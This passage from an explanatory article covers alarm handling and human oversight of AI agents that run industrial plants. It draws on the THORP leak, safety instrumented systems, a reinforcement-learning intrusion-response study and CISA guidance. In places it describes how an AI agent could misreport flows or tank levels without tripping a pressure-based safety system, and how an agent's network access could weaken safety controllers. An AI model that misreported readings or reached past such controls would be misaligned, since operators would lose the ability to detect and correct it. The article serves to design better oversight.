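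The first sump also had a level gauge that should have raised the alarm. It needed a little acid in the sump to work and gave a "low" alarm when there was too little. Livens and Bodel, in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, report that it had been in low alarm for 85% of its operating time since 2000. Supervisors paid little attention, partly because the plant's official safety analysis treated only high alarms as significant. The gauge didn't show a high level even with 83,000 litres in the cell. Livens and Bodel attribute this to a stuck float that came free when someone tapped the tube, while the operator's inquiry blamed a wrongly set air supply.

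DOE counts more than 100 spurious alarms from this gauge between July 2004 and March 2005, of which operators investigated two. That is about one every three days, far fewer than the 17 a day in the tank example, but the staff had many other alarms to handle. According to Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)*, new alarms pushed older ones down the screen, which also showed alarms from equipment the operators weren't responsible for.

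The plant kept material accounts to show that nobody had diverted nuclear material, but a mass balance eventually exposed the leak. The figures could take more than a month to produce after each run. When they showed a gap, staff doubted the arithmetic because they thought a modern, fully welded plant couldn't lose so much. A company might likewise dismiss a failed balance if its AI agent has performed well for two years.

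Nobody was hurt, because the steel-lined cell served as a second container and could hold three times as much. The operator pleaded guilty to three offences and paid a £500,000 fine, and HSE did not consent to a restart until January 2007. A smaller leak in 1998 had led to 28 recommendations, most of them about the sumps, their gauges and sampling. The company kept no formal record of how far staff had carried them out.

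### Choosing a response

An operator can choose a response to an alarm by comparing its cost with the loss it is likely to prevent. A response is worthwhile if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, L is the loss the response would prevent, and C is the response's cost. If one alarm in 6,300 is real, a $100 inspection is worthwhile only if it could prevent a loss of more than $630,000, and a $20,000 shutdown only if it could prevent a loss of more than $126 million. If the operator waits for a cluster of alarms and one cluster in four is real, the same shutdown is worthwhile for a loss above $80,000.

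| Response | What a false alarm costs | What a delay costs |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | almost nothing | evidence may disappear, and any harm continues until somebody reads the log |
| Ask a person | some minutes of work, and some trust in the next alarm | the agent keeps full control until the person decides |
| Restrict the agent | slower or less efficient work | the agent can still misuse the permissions it has |
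| Hand over to a simpler controller | less efficient operation and a disturbance during the switch | the simpler controller may take over a plant that is already hard to recover |
| Stop the process | lost production, a restart and sometimes danger | damage may occur before the process stops |

Logging makes sense for every alarm, but HSE found that THORP had no formal log of the alarms that remained active. Asking a person works only if that person has time. At ten minutes each, 17 false alarms a day take almost three hours. The person also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

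Some responses take longer than the time available. A pump that loses its flow within seconds, as one did at SWaT, needs an automatic response, but if a reactor takes hours to become unsafe, someone has time to visit it.

Restricting the agent can allow time for a slower check. For instance, the monitor could let the agent keep dosing acid but not change the dose by more than 5% until an engineer has looked at the tank. Such a restriction is easy to reverse, but frequent false alarms would still limit the agent's work. If each restriction lasts half an hour, 17 false alarms a day would keep the agent restricted for more than eight hours.

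After an alarm, the agent can hand over to a simpler controller, such as one that switches a pump on at one level and off at another. This helps if the agent is at fault, but it may not help if a gauge is faulty, because the simpler controller would act on the same false reading. Where possible, the simpler controller should therefore use a different gauge from the suspect one.

### Why stopping can be dangerous

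A physical system can still be dangerous after its controller stops. A drone that stops its motors in flight will fall. If an agent stops every pump at a chemical reactor, the reaction may keep producing heat with no cooling. If an agent stops the pumps that supply a town, people continue to draw water, the pressure falls, and dirty water can enter the pipes through cracks.

Engineers define a safe state for each process in advance, a condition it can stay in without causing harm. The safe state often requires some equipment to keep running. A furnace's fuel valve normally closes if it loses power, while a cooling-water valve may need to open. Reaching a safe state can also take several steps in order, such as cutting the feed, continuing to cool and then slowly releasing pressure. An alarm that only cuts the power could interrupt these steps.

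In hazardous plants, a separate safety system usually carries out these steps. It has its own sensors, controller and valves or switches, and it acts when a measured quantity passes a fixed limit. If the pressure in a vessel gets too high, the safety system closes the feed valve regardless of what the main controller has commanded. Many such systems use three sensors and act when two agree, so one faulty sensor cannot stop the plant by itself or prevent a necessary stop.

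A safety system that triggers at a pressure limit can prevent an explosion even if every invariant has failed to detect the cause. It doesn't check whether reports are consistent, so an agent could misreport flows for years without triggering it, as long as the pressure stayed below the limit. An operator who has a safety system can respond to most failed balances with an inspection, because the system protects against the worst outcomes while people investigate.

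This works only if the agent can't reach the safety system. In 2017, intruders attacked the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware later called Triton. The safety system shut the plant down, and nobody was hurt. Connecting an AI agent to the same network as the safety controllers would weaken the protection they provide, even if the agent had no instructions to use the controllers.

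Automatic stops also give an adversary another way to cause harm. If one failed check shuts down a plant, anyone who can falsify one reading can shut it down. Requiring independent gauges to agree before a shutdown makes this harder, but slows the response when only one of them detects a real problem.

### A program that decides when to reboot

Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained an AI agent to decide how to respond to intrusions. It defends a small industrial network with three supervisory computers and two controllers that run two water tanks. An intruder starts in the company's office network and tries to reach the tanks. The agent chooses between doing nothing and resetting one computer, one tank process, or everything. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its address and passwords, which shuts the intruder out but can briefly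 interrupt operations.

Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six numbers: the total count of data packets between the parts of the network, one count for each supervisory computer and one for each tank controller. It never learns directly how far the intruder has got. The most successful version keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network, updates them with each new set of counts, and uses them to calculate how likely it is that the intruder has taken over each computer or tank.

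Le and Stadler trained the agent to minimise a total penalty. A corrupted tank adds 10 points per step, and a computer from which the intruder has learned to control the tanks adds 3.5. Resetting a computer adds 2 points and resetting a tank process adds 3. With these weights, a tank reset lowers the expected penalty within one step if the chance that the tank is corrupted exceeds 30%. Resetting everything adds 12, so it rarely makes sense when only one tank is in doubt.

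The researchers attacked a software replica of the network and recorded its traffic for 14 days to learn what traffic looks like during an attack. They then trained the agent in a faster simulation and tested it on the replica against three kinds of intruder. One headed straight for the tanks, one explored first, and one avoided equipment that the agent had recently reset. Against all three, the version with 500 guesses performed nearly as well as an idealised agent that could observe the intruder directly. In the simulation, it also beat a simple rule that resets equipment once the expected cost passes a threshold. Versions that used only the latest packet counts did worse, and giving them four sets of counts instead of one tended not to help.

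The results depend on some generous assumptions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent updates its guesses using a model of the intruder's behavior, so it has a description of its opponent in advance. Le and Stadler also assume that resets take effect immediately, and they did not test other networks or kinds of attack. They leave operational safety to future work, so the cost score does not prevent the agent from rebooting a tank process at a dangerous moment.

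The base rate of attacks may be the bigger problem. Every test episode had an intruder, whereas a real plant may go years without one, so the published scores don't measure how often the agent would reboot a healthy process. Training on mostly quiet periods might make the agent more cautious about rebooting, but would also give it fewer attacks to learn from.

The agent also receives no physical measurements, so it could easily miss an AI system with legitimate access that misreported a tank level. A tank balance would be a natural seventh input, though nobody has tried it. Pogorelec suggests a more modest use of the research, in which a screen shows how likely it is that an intruder has taken over each computer and a person decides what to do.

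### What official guidance asks for

In joint guidance published in December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies hold people responsible for safety in plants that use AI and state that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. Where an AI system does change how a plant runs, they recommend using safety limits, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state as points at which a person has to step in.

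The agencies ask operators to set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant falls back to a system without AI. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators' safety procedures and emergency plans should cover the AI system's possible failures and how to bypass or replace it. Operators should also keep staff in practice, since people who rely on AI for years may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. The suggested training includes having staff check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses.

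Some of the recommendations would help an investigator after an alarm. CISA asks operators to log the AI system's inputs and outputs, and to give the system its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and other machines. Without a separate identity, an investigator couldn't tell whether the agent or a night-shift engineer had switched off a pump.

Human oversight can fail as it did at THORP if the person in the loop receives too many false alarms. The agencies partly address this by asking operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real events. Their example of a maintenance system requires false alarms to be rare and to come with context. But the guidance is voluntary and sets no numerical limits, so each operator has to decide how many alarms one person can properly investigate in a shift.

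More recently, CISA, the NSA and the standards agency NIST released ten practices for preparing for incidents involving superintelligence, according to Nozomi Networks' *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT*. Nozomi links the practices to equipment inventories, anomaly detection and network visibility, all of which it sells.
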